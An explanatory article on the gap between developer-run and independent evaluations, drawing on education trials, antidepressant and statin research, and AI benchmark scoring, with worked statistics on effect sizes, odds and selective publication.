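# Why results shrink when someone other than the developer does the evaluation: education, medicine and AI

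## What the gap is and how it is measured

An evaluation gap is the difference between the result a developer reports for its product and the result independent evaluators get. A publisher's trial of its reading programme may find larger gains than a university's trial of the same programme. A drug may look better in the manufacturer's trials than in a public agency's, and an AI model may score higher in the company's announcement than when an outside laboratory repeats the test. A developer evaluation is one that the maker or seller runs, pays for or commissions. An independent evaluation is done by people who have no stake in the product and whom the developer does not pay or direct.

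The gap is the developer's figure minus the independent one. It is positive when the developer's figure is more favorable, but it can also be zero or negative. A positive gap does not show which figure is more accurate, because an outside team that runs a product badly will get a result that is too low.

The size of the gap matters because people use these figures to choose between products. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* that a school system choosing between two programmes may buy the worse one if the seller's studies overstate its benefit.

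### Effect sizes

Much of the evidence in education and medicine comes from randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign people or whole classes to receive the product or join a comparison group. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the product caused the difference.

That difference comes in the units of whatever test the researchers used, and four points on one reading test may mean more than ten on another. To put results on one scale, researchers divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average:

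effect size (d) = (mean of treated group − mean of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The *Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0* (2022) of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's service for reviewing education research, gives an example of how to calculate an effect size. The 39 pupils in a programme average 59.12 on a reading test, the 41 in the comparison group average 54.34, and the standard deviation is 11.94. Dividing the difference of 4.78 points by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size, gives an effect size of 0.40. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to its 66th percentile.

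In an invented example, a reading programme has an effect of d = 0.34 in its developer's trial and d = 0.20 in an independent one. The developer's result is 1.7 times the independent result, which is the average ratio Wolf and colleagues found when comparing the two kinds of trial within the same programme. The difference is 0.14 standard deviations. The average pupil in the programme stands at about the 63rd percentile of the comparison group on the developer's figure and about the 58th on the independent one. The same gap can therefore be reported as "nearly twice as large" or as "five percentile places". The ratio can also mislead when the independent result is close to zero. Effects of 0.05 and 0.01 have a ratio of 5, but hardly any teacher would notice the difference.

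Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. The standard error of a result is how much it would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with different pupils, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. In the Clearinghouse's example the standard error is 0.22, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to one of about 0.8. Two trials of that size could not detect a gap of 0.14. Distinguishing such a gap from chance would take about 1,600 pupils in each trial, and more if the researchers assigned whole classes, because classmates resemble each other. Researchers therefore have to pool many pairs of trials to measure the gap.

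The standard deviation can also distort the comparison. Suppose both trials of the invented programme found the same raw gain, 3.4 points. If the developer's pupils were much alike, with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.34. If the independent team's pupils varied more, with a standard deviation of 17, it is 0.20. The ratio of 1.7 between the two effect sizes then comes entirely from the difference in how much the pupils varied.

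Real studies differ by far more than this. In *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) compared reading trials that counted the words a child reads correctly in a minute, all from low- and middle-income countries. One extra word per minute equalled 0.03 standard deviations in a South African study and 0.55 in a Ugandan one. When they ranked results by words gained instead of effect size, one from Yemen fell from 5th to 58th.

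### Why AI scores need other units

AI developers mostly report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is the share of tasks the model gets right. A benchmark has no untreated group and no spread of pupils' scores to divide by.

Say a developer reports 90% and an outside laboratory gets 85%. That is a drop of 5 percentage points. It is also a rise in errors from 10% to 15%, half as many again. The odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) fall from 9 to about 5.7, a factor of about 1.6. All three statements are correct, and how alarming the drop looks depends on which one a writer picks. It depends as well on where on the scale the five points fall:

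| Developer's score → independent score | Errors | Odds of success fall by a factor of | Converted to an effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% → 50% | 45% → 50% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 90% → 85% | 10% → 15% | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| 99% → 94% | 1% → 6% | 6.3 | 1.12 |

There is a statistical case for preferring odds to points. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to an S-shaped curve:

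score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve is steepest there and flattens towards both ends, so gaining a point near the top takes a larger increase in capability than gaining one in the middle. The logarithm of the odds equals α(C − D), so a drop from 90% to 85% reflects a capability difference 2.3 times as large as a drop from 55% to 50%. The formula is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues say. It reduces capability to one number, and scores on real benchmarks do not always range from 0% to 100%. Guessing alone earns about 25% on four-option questions, and faulty questions can keep the best models below full marks.

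The last column of the table uses the Clearinghouse's own conversion for pass-or-fail outcomes, which divides the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.65. The resulting 0.28 is not comparable with the 0.14 from the reading trials, so it does not show that the AI gap is twice as large. The 0.14 is a difference between two effects, each of which compares pupils who had the programme with pupils who did not. The 0.28 is calculated from 90% and 85%, which are scores that involve no such comparison. The standard deviation in the reading trials also describes how much pupils vary, while the one in the conversion belongs to a hypothetical scale underlying the right and wrong answers.

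Ratios are no better, because they depend on the baseline. Dividing the developer's 90% by the laboratory's 85% gives a ratio of 1.06, which is trivial next to 1.7. If each score is instead measured as a gain over an older model that got 80%, the developer found a gain of 10 points and the laboratory found 5, a ratio of 2. If the older model got 84%, the ratio is 6, even though the product and the two tests are the same.

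Converting percentages to effect sizes stops being useful to most readers when the percentages are close to 0% or 100%. The Clearinghouse gives the example of 99.8% against 99.5%, a difference of three cases in a thousand that converts to an effect size of 0.56. This matters for AI safety results because they often measure rare failures. If the failure rate is 0.2% in the developer's test and 0.5% in an outsider's, the gap is only 0.3 percentage points, but failures are two and a half times as frequent in the outsider's test. Readers need both raw rates to judge the gap.

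Benchmark scores also have standard errors. A score of 90% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2 points if the questions represent a larger pool of similar ones. *New Report*, a 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its statistical work, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider pool from which they could have come. When two laboratories use the same 200 questions, the same chance selection affects both scores, so a five-point gap between them may be well beyond chance for that benchmark. It is less certain that the gap would be as large on 200 other questions.

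### How much the two evaluations share

The loosest comparison is between developers' studies of some products and independent studies of others. A buyer can use it to see how much higher developers' reported results typically are, but not why. If companies mostly test intensive tutoring and universities mostly test cheap changes to whole-class lessons, the companies' average will be higher even if every trial is run honestly and every test is fair.

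Comparing developer and independent studies of the same product removes that explanation, since both evaluate the same tutoring. The studies can still differ in their pupils, their tests, what the comparison schools were doing and how well the staff delivered the lessons. Researchers can adjust for these differences statistically, as Wolf and colleagues did for some, but only where somebody recorded them. The method also leaves out every product that only its developer has studied, and the gaps for those products may be larger or smaller.

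The tightest comparison is between the developer's and an outside evaluator's results for the same product on the same test. This is rarely possible in schools, because repeating the test requires new pupils. It is common in AI, because an outside laboratory can put the same questions to the same model. If the scores differ, the difference must come from how each side ran the test, how it marked the answers, or chance.

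Two evaluations that put the same questions to the same model may still differ in the model's version or the software around it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding about one version of a model needs fresh review once the developer deploys an update. Identical questions can also reach a model through different harnesses (the software around the model, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and limits on computation). *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators hold the scoring constant in every case. It allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about the model's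 ability.

When the developer and an outside evaluator get the same score on the same test, this shows only that the score is reproducible. If the test favors the product, or if its questions were in the model's training data, both will get the same inflated score and the gap will be zero.

### Possible causes

A developer may choose a test that closely matches what its product teaches, or compare the product with a weak rival. The people who mark the results may know which ones are supposed to look good. Developers may publish only their favourable trials. A result selected because it was high also tends to fall on a repeat, even when the product is unchanged. The developer's own staff may use the product with more skill than anyone else will, in which case the higher figure accurately describes how it performs in expert hands. A product tuned on one set of pupils, patients or questions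 may also do worse on new ones.

### Five questions about independence

These causes work through different decisions, which different people may control, and the word "independent" doesn't show who controlled which. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. For a particular result, five questions cover most of this: who wrote the test, who ran it, who paid, who chose the evaluator, and who decided whether to publish.

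The people who write a test are often not the ones who run it. Adan and colleagues report that in a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record shows no model runs by Kenya. Outside evaluators also commonly run tests that somebody else wrote, and the network's guidance is written for evaluators in that position. Some outside assessors may run no tests at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, lists confirming a company's own evaluations as one use of third-party assessment, along with bringing in independent methods.

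Who paid for an evaluation and who chose the evaluator are also separate questions. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluation of the most advanced AI models typically happens when the company agrees to it or when the company commissions and pays for it. In the first case, the evaluator may take no money from the developer but still depend on its permission. Control over publication is another separate question, because a company can pay for a study and leave the researchers free to publish it, or pay nothing and grant access only if they agree not to publish.

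Studies of the gap rarely make all these distinctions. Wolf and colleagues put a trial in the developer group if the developer conducted or funded it. A trial run by a university team under a publisher's contract is therefore grouped with trials run by the publisher's own staff, and we cannot tell from the ratio of 1.7 whether running the study or paying for it matters more.

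## The size of the gap in education and in drug trials

Wolf and colleagues found a large gap, the ratio of 1.7, in reading and mathematics studies that the What Works Clearinghouse had already vetted for quality. Poor research by developers, the simplest explanation for such a gap, is therefore less likely to account for it than it would be among unvetted studies.

In 2019 The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, described a working version of their analysis, which covered about 170 studies, some from as far back as 1984. There were 96 independent studies and 73 with some tie to the product. A tie meant that the inventor, the distributor or an employee of either took part in the research, or that the developer hired an outside researcher to do it. Study reports did not always disclose who had paid, so a school official could not have classified every study from the reports alone.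 Rebecca Wolf often had to ask the researchers.

In the working version, the average effect in developers' studies was 70% larger than in independent ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because the two sets of studies may have covered different programmes and pupils. Younger pupils gain more than older ones, and Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education*, found effects roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones across 645 studies. The developers' effects were still larger after Wolf adjusted for such differences.

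Comparing studies of the same programme is more informative. The working version had 18 programmes with both kinds of study, and the developers' effects were about 80% larger. In the published article they are 1.7 times as large, or 70% larger, so the 80% figure should no longer be used. This 70% figure, from 2020, is for studies of the same programme, whereas the 70% figure from 2019 is for all the studies together. With only 18 programmes, a few unusual ones could change the ratio considerably.

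According to the published abstract, the programmes developers evaluated "were not simply more effective" than the others. This counters the defence that companies pay for trials of their best products. It doesn't rule out that developers' staff deliver a programme better than strangers do, because better delivery could raise results even when the programme is the same.

Wolf and colleagues are cautious about what causes the gap, but they saw some signs that developers withhold poor results more often than independent researchers do. An independent researcher usually has a government or foundation grant, and the funder expects a report whatever the result. A company can decide that a failed trial was only a pilot and leave it unpublished. Developers also often write their own tests.

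Some of the difference comes from which pupils the researchers count. Wolf found a developer study that dropped some pupils from the programme group after random assignment. The reading specialist Timothy Shanahan recalled a study that removed struggling readers who had not finished the programme but kept the struggling readers in the comparison group. If a programme has no effect and scores follow a bell curve, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of the programme group still raises that group's average by about 0.2 standard deviations, which many schools would take for a good result.

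### What independent trials of school programmes find

A ratio of 1.7 means little unless we know the size of the independent effects it multiplies. The best evidence on that comes from England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) and the National Center for Education Evaluation (NCEE) in the United States, which commission large trials and publish all of them. Both funders have independent evaluators assign the pupils and analyse the data, and both require researchers to fix the measures and analyses in advance. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 of these trials, with 1.2 million pupils in total.

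The average effect size was 0.06 for each funder. In the 82 EEF trials the median was 0.01, so about half of the programmes did no better than what the comparison schools were already doing. A few large results, the largest 0.74, pull the average up. When Lortie-Forgues and Inglis gave more precise trials more weight, the EEF average fell to 0.03. Only 18% of the EEF trials found an effect clearly above zero.

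Applicants to the EEF have to supply evidence that their programme works, and reviewers assess it before the foundation pays for a trial, which costs around £500,000. Researchers have usually put the typical effect size of an educational programme between 0.25 and 0.50, which is four to eight times what the commissioned trials found.

The evaluation gap accounts for at most part of that drop. Academics with nothing to sell did much of the older research. Some of the older studies lacked random assignment, used tests that closely matched the lessons, or gave the comparison group nothing in place of the programme. Journals were also more likely to publish studies with good results. The commissioned trials changed all of this at the same time as they introduced independent evaluation.

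The commissioned trials suggest that Wolf and colleagues' independent studies also overstate effects. Jacob notes in *A framework for learning from null results* that about half of the Clearinghouse's randomized trials in mathematics and literacy found no effect, while 77% of the EEF and NCEE trials failed to find a clear benefit. Jacob attributes this difference partly to the fact that the Clearinghouse can only review studies that somebody chose to release, whereas the commissioned trials are published regardless of their results. If some disappointing independent studies are also missing from the Clearinghouse, developers' results would exceed the average of a complete set of independent studies by more than the reported 70%.

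An independent trial of a single programme may leave its effect very uncertain. Half of the 141 trials had a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) at least 0.24 standard deviations wide. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, extended the EEF series to 2025, with 119 trials, and found no appreciable improvement in precision.

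Suppose a programme has the average independent effect of 0.06 and its developer reports 1.7 times as much, about 0.10, a gap of 0.04. A trial with a confidence interval 0.24 wide has a standard error of about 0.06, and the difference between two such trials has a standard error of about 0.09. The gap is less than half of that, so a school comparing one developer trial with one EEF trial can't tell whether the developer exaggerated. The school also can't assume that the independent figure is closer to the truth, because Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged 40% of the trials uninformative, meaning the data were about as consistent with an effective programme as with an ineffective one.

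### What a count of favourable trials measures

Researchers have studied sponsorship in medicine for longer, but most of them count favourable trials instead of measuring effects. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, is the standard summary. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Pooled results from 25 of the papers showed that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the sponsor's product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, based on 29 papers.

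These numbers are risk ratios, the share of company studies with a favourable result divided by the share of other studies with one. If half of the independent trials are favourable, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of the company trials are. It does not mean that the drug looks 27% better, because each trial counts only as favourable or not, regardless of how favourable it was.

The risk ratio for favourable results is only loosely related to the gap in effect size. Suppose a result counts as favourable when the benefit is statistically significant. In trials of 400 patients, a drug with an effect size of 0.20 gets a favourable result about half the time, and an effect of 0.23 is enough to raise that to 64%. In trials of 100 patients, the corresponding effects are 0.39 and 0.46. The same risk ratio of 1.27 therefore fits a gap of 0.03 or 0.07, and in both cases the company's effect is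 about 18% larger, not 27%. For a drug with an effect of 0.50, nearly every trial of 400 patients is favourable whoever pays for it, so a company could double the reported effect and the risk ratio would stay at about 1.

Nineteen of the papers looked at effect sizes. The reviewers could not combine them because the papers reported their data differently and the results varied. So the review supports the claim that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often, but it gives no average for how much better sponsorship makes the products look.

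Company studies in the review were no worse than others at random assignment or at following patients to the end. They met the standard for blinding 1.25 times as often. Blinding means keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment. These methods therefore do not explain the difference. However, the conclusions of company studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did. Many of these trials would pass a checklist of good methods, and Cochrane's reviewers concluded that the bias lies in something the standard checklists do not pick up.

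Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined the 600 most-cited trials of those years. Industry paid for all or part of 409 of them, and 89% of these reached a conclusion in favour of the sponsor's product. The share was 92% where industry was the only funder and 80% where it shared the cost. These figures don't measure a gap, because there is no matching set of independent trials of the same treatments, and successful trials probably attract more citations.

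### The same drugs under different sponsors

To measure the gap in drug trials, a researcher needs trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares such trials for psychiatric drugs. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next decade and a half paid for trials against Prozac, Eli Lilly's best-seller. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 trials were randomized, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

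Oostrom extended this to 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics, using earlier reviews that had searched for every available trial. Her main analysis covers 509 published trials. She counts a drug as sponsored in a trial if its maker or marketer paid for the trial or employed an author, if the data came from company documents, or if the authors named the company in their acknowledgements or conflicts of interest. As in Wolf and colleagues' study, a university team with company money therefore counts as sponsored. Leaving out the cases that rest on a conflict-of-interest statement alone makes little difference.

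The trials of a single drug, paroxetine, show how her method works. In trials that the drug's maker sponsored, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% of patients on placebo, a dummy pill. The drug's advantage was therefore 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The gap is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo result matters because patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials. With the Clearinghouse's conversion for pass-or-fail outcomes, paroxetine's effect size is about 0.41 in the sponsored trials and 0.07 in the others.

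Paroxetine is an extreme case. To get an average, Oostrom fitted an equation to all the drugs at once, which in simplified form is:

relative efficacy = G + β × S + adjustments + chance

Relative efficacy is how much better a drug did than the placebo in its trial, or than the least effective drug if there was no placebo. G is a separate constant for each drug in each pairing, so Effexor has one constant against Prozac and another against placebo. S is 1 if the drug's maker sponsored the trial and 0 if not. The model also adjusts for the year of publication and the rating scale. Because G accounts for how a drug typically does in a given pairing, β reflects only what changes when the sponsor changes.

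Sponsorship adds an estimated 0.17 standard deviations (β) to a drug's relative efficacy, which is 49% of the average of 0.35 across the trials. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial, where the average chance was 39%.

The 0.17 is not comparable with effect sizes from schools, because Oostrom's standard deviation describes how much results vary between groups of patients, and groups vary much less than individual people do. The percentage is easier to compare with the 1.7 for school programmes, but the two are calculated slightly differently. Wolf and colleagues divide developers' results by independent ones, whereas Oostrom divides the extra efficacy by an average across both sponsored and unsponsored drugs.

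The 49% also blends two different comparisons. Sometimes the alternative to a company's own trial is a trial by a government agency or a university, and sometimes it is a trial by a rival company. Oostrom separates them:

| Trials compared | Added by sponsorship (SD) | Average relative efficacy (SD) | Added share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drug pairs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Pairs with at least one unsponsored trial | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
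| Industry-funded trials only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

Suppose a company's involvement raises its own drug's relative result by some amount b. A public agency has no favourite and adds nothing, so its trial and the company's differ by b. A rival company has its own drug to promote and lowers the result by about b, so the two companies' trials differ by about 2b. The estimates of 0.16 and 0.25 roughly fit this pattern. An independent evaluator has no favourite either, so 39% is the closer estimate of how much a drug's advantage depends on its maker's involvement. The 83% measures how much results can differ between two companies that each have a drug to promote.

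In 1996 a review without industry sponsorship concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the rival antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Its researchers criticised the earlier work for inadequate doses, and critics of the trial replied that its patients were too seriously depressed for anyone to expect the herb to help.

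The 39% estimate has weaknesses. Only 54 of the 509 trials were neutral, meaning they included no sponsored drug. Sponsored trials also tend to come earlier in a drug's history, when lucky results may have helped it win approval. When Oostrom kept only post-approval trials in the whole sample, the effect of sponsorship shrank by 15%. The antipsychotics, about a quarter of the data, show no clear effect on their own.

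The gap is not universal either. Oostrom could calculate it, as with paroxetine, for 42 combinations of drugs. It favored the sponsored drug in 31 of them and was absent or reversed in the other 11. Many combinations have only a few trials, so some of the reversals are probably due to chance, as some of the large positive gaps must be.

### Where the drug gap comes from

Oostrom tested two explanations: that sponsors design trials to suit their drugs, and that they publish the trials that went well.

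To test the role of design, she first estimated how each drug's results vary with recorded features such as dose, trial length, number of patients, their age and sex, how ill they were at the start and how many dropped out. She then predicted each drug's result in each trial from these features alone. If sponsors were choosing designs that favoured their drugs, those drugs should have had better predicted results. The predicted advantage was 0.006 standard deviations, about 4% of the total advantage.

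The 4% estimate is very imprecise because the data are thin, and the interval around it runs from −38% to 45%. At the top of that range, design would explain nearly half of the gap. At the bottom, the sponsors' designs would have worked against their own drugs, and the gap would have been more than a third larger if the designs had been equal. The estimate also leaves out features that nobody recorded, such as how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the pills. It doesn't cover the choice of rival drug either, because Oostrom compares only trials of the same pair of drugs. She found separately that sponsors pick weaker rivals, so the full advantage companies get from running their own trials is larger than her main figure.

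Selective publication explains more of the gap, but how much depends on assumptions about trials that nobody outside the company has seen. Oostrom found that sponsored drugs with better results were more likely to have those results published, and that this link was much weaker for unsponsored drugs. When she added 77 unpublished trials to the published ones, the effect of sponsorship fell by 20%.

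There must be more unpublished trials than that. To estimate how many, Oostrom selected 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 from the US government's public register. Her sample contained results for only 23% of them, so she reasoned that about four trials had taken place for each one with known results. Counting each of the 77 unpublished trials four times reduces the effect of sponsorship by about 50%. If every trial in the sample, published or not, represents four trials, and all those missing from the sample resemble the 77, the effect falls by about 90%, but this means counting each unpublished trial 19 times.

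The 90% figure therefore rests on a small set of trials whose results happened to become available. Selective publication could explain even more of the gap if the results that stayed hidden were worse than those, but it would explain less if many of the missing trials stopped early for mundane reasons. Oostrom calls the exercise back-of-the-envelope, and the estimates have large standard errors, so the range from 20% to 90% is a better summary than any single number in it.

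Pre-registration offers a separate check because it makes it harder for a company to conceal a trial. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. If hidden trials are behind the gap, it should have shrunk after that, and the effect of sponsorship was clearly smaller after 2005 than before. The effect was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, although that difference is less certain because only 12% of the sample was registered. Oostrom does not attribute the whole decline to registration, since a 2007 US law required companies to report results and expectations about openness were changing over the same years.

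The trials in her sample date from 1969 to 2015, with an average publication year of 2001, so her average mostly describes trials from before these reforms. A company trial that began this year would probably show a smaller gap. The old trials still matter to patients because doctors still prescribe the drugs they tested. Prozac and Zoloft, for example, were both approved by 1991 and remain among the most common antidepressants.

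### Animal studies of statins

In animal studies of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, the gap runs the other way. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, gathered experiments that tested statins as a treatment for atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries. Most of the animals were rabbits or mice. Studies without industry sponsorship gave larger estimates of the drugs' efficacy. The researchers had expected industry-sponsored studies to show larger effects, as happens in human trials.

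Krauth and colleagues found an average effect size of 1.99 in the 23 studies funded only from outside industry and 0.73 in the 15 with some industry funding, a ratio of 2.7. A different way of averaging the studies lowers the ratio to 2. The gap remained when they looked only at studies with blinding.

The written conclusions showed the opposite pattern. They favoured the statin in 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies and in 21 of the 28 without industry funding, a risk ratio of 1.26, though with so few studies the difference could be chance. Someone who counted favourable conclusions, as many of the papers in Cochrane's review did, would have reported the usual industry bias, even though the effects measured in the industry-funded experiments were less than half as large.

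Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company's interests change as a drug moves towards the market. Before human trials, an inflated result leads the company to spend heavily on a drug that will fail. Once human trials begin, a good result helps to win approval and sales. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Academic researchers also have reasons to prefer a striking result, even when they have no product to sell.

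The comparison is weaker than Oostrom's in several ways. Only three of the industry studies were funded by industry alone, and almost none of the papers stated the sponsor's role. Krauth and colleagues did not compare trials that tested the same statin against the same alternative but had different funders. Results also varied widely among the studies without industry money.

The larger independent figure is probably not accurate either. None of the experiments, whoever funded them, reported calculating in advance how many animals were needed or hiding the upcoming group assignments from the staff who allocated the animals. About half did not report assigning the animals at random. Of the 49 studies with usable data, 46 found that statins helped, and Krauth and colleagues suspect that unfavourable experiments went unpublished. They cite a survey of Dutch animal laboratories that suggests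 industry leaves more of its animal research unpublished than other funders do, so the few published company studies may not reflect what companies found.

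## Who chooses the test

A reading programme that teaches 200 new words can show a large effect on a test of those words but may show almost none on a general vocabulary test, which draws on the many thousands of words a child might know. Both results can be correct, because the first test measures whether pupils learned the words they were taught and the second measures how much their vocabulary grew overall. A developer who picks the test can therefore raise the effect size without changing the programme.

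### Tests that match the lessons

Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, call a test treatment-inherent if it covers content that the programme group studied and the comparison group did not. A treatment-independent test covers content that both groups studied equally. They compared the two kinds in the What Works Clearinghouse's reading and mathematics reviews and found much larger effects on treatment-inherent tests in every comparison. Because only the programme group had studied the material on those tests, part of the effect shows only that pupils know more about a topic after lessons on it. Slavin and Madden recommended that reviewers leave such tests out or report them separately, instead of averaging them with the others as the Clearinghouse was doing.

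Broad tests can understate a programme's effect. Suppose a programme teaches fractions, and the share of fraction questions its pupils get right rises from 50% to 75%. On a state mathematics test with 40 questions, four of them on fractions, that adds an average of one mark. If marks have a standard deviation of 8, the effect size is about 0.13. On a test of 20 fraction questions with a standard deviation of 5, the same improvement adds five marks, for an effect size of 1.0. Many of the large independent trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reviewed were too imprecise to reliably distinguish an effect of 0.13 from zero. If such a trial used the state test, it could miss the improvement in fractions that a school bought the programme to achieve.

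Cheung and Slavin found that effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests, across their 645 studies. The difference remained when they adjusted for sample size and research design. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023), in *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, looked at the question in more detail with 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies in the Clearinghouse's collection. Wolf and Harbatkin sorted the tests into four kinds:

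| Kind of measure | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, broad | Someone other than the study's researchers or the programme's developer | Achievement in a whole subject |
| Independent, narrow | Someone other than the study's researchers or the programme's developer | Particular elements of a subject |
| Non-independent, developer | The programme's developer | Broad or narrow |
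| Non-independent, researcher | The study's authors | Broad or narrow |

The non-independent measures gave larger effects, and differences in study quality, pupils, programmes or implementation fidelity did not account for this. The most convincing evidence comes from studies that used both kinds of measure, where the non-independent ones gave effects between 0.24 and 0.32 standard deviations larger. The pupils, teachers and lessons are the same for both measures, so better teaching by the developer's staff cannot explain the difference.

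It is harder to tell whether authorship or narrowness matters more. Studies often do not reproduce the tests that their researchers or developers wrote, so Wolf and Harbatkin could not classify those tests as broad or narrow. They found that non-independent and independent tests overlap very little in what they measure. A school whose pupils will sit an independent exam therefore learns little from a good result on the developer's test.

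Academics with nothing to sell also write their own tests, so the choice of test adds to the gap between developers and independent evaluators only if developers use their own tests more often. Suppose a self-made test adds 0.28 to an effect, the middle of the range above. If half of developers' results and a tenth of independent results come from self-made tests, the average gap grows by 0.11, which would be most of the 0.14 in the reading example at the start. If both groups use such tests equally often, the gap doesn't change, though both groups' results still overstate the effect for a school interested in broad achievement.

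### When a few questions carry the gain

An effect size summarizes a whole test, so very different patterns of answers can produce the same one. On a ten-question test, a programme that helps a great deal with two questions and hardly at all with the other eight can have the same effect size as one that helps equally with all ten.

| | Uneven programme | Even programme |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in correct answers, questions 1 to 8 | 2 percentage points each | 7.6 percentage points each |
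| Rise in correct answers, questions 9 and 10 | 30 percentage points each | 7.6 percentage points each |
| Average marks gained, out of ten | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Effect size, all ten questions | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Effect size, questions 1 to 8 only | 0.08 | 0.30 |

(The last row assumes a standard deviation of 2 on the shorter test.) Two questions account for 79% of the first programme's gain. If another researcher tests the same skill with ten different questions, none resembling those two, the effect will drop to about 0.08. The second programme's effect should stay about the same. A reader who sees only the effect size of 0.30 can't tell the programmes apart.

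A good test can show uneven gains. If a programme teaches pupils to add fractions and only questions 9 and 10 of a ten-question test cover that skill, those two questions are the relevant ones, and including the other eight in the score makes a real improvement look smaller.

Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, checked how much of the difference between the two kinds of test comes from uneven gains of this sort. They needed pupils' answers to each question, which few studies release, and found them for 54 effect sizes from 32 randomized trials in countries including the United States, Liberia and India. Of these effect sizes, 35 came from tests made by researchers and 19 from independent tests.

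The average effect was 0.10 on the independent tests and 0.14 higher on the researcher-made ones. Effects also varied more from question to question on the researcher-made tests, typically differing from the test's average by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 on the independent tests.

Gilbert and Soland found that each additional 0.1 of variation in gains between questions went with an overall effect 0.05 larger. This fits better with the idea that researchers try to write questions that suit their programme but guess right about only some of them. Gilbert and Soland also considered whether gains might be uneven because an independent test suits a programme badly, so that only a few of its questions pick up the improvement, but uneven gains would then go with small effects.

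However, adjusting for this variation reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12, so uneven gains explain about 15% of it in this sample. The close match between test and lessons may still explain much of the rest, because the adjustment doesn't account for a test on which *every* question suits the programme. A test of 20 taught words, for example, would show similarly large gains on all 20, leaving no unevenness to adjust for.

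Effects can vary widely between questions on the same test. In one US trial of a first-grade programme, the average effect on a vocabulary test was about 0.5, but the effect on one word, "settle", was above 3. According to the study, the programme had not taught that word directly, so an outlying question is weak evidence that teachers were coaching pupils for the test. Gilbert and Soland also cite work on 15 other trials. In one of them, dropping a single question cut the effect by 40%.

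Gilbert and Soland's estimate of 0.12 is uncertain. Few of the trials used both kinds of test, so the comparison is mostly between different programmes with different pupils and lacks the main strength of Wolf and Harbatkin's within-study figures. When Gilbert and Soland added the subject of the test to the analysis, the gap fell to 0.08, with a standard error of 0.05, so it could be due to chance. They also counted a test as researcher-made if they could not trace its origin.

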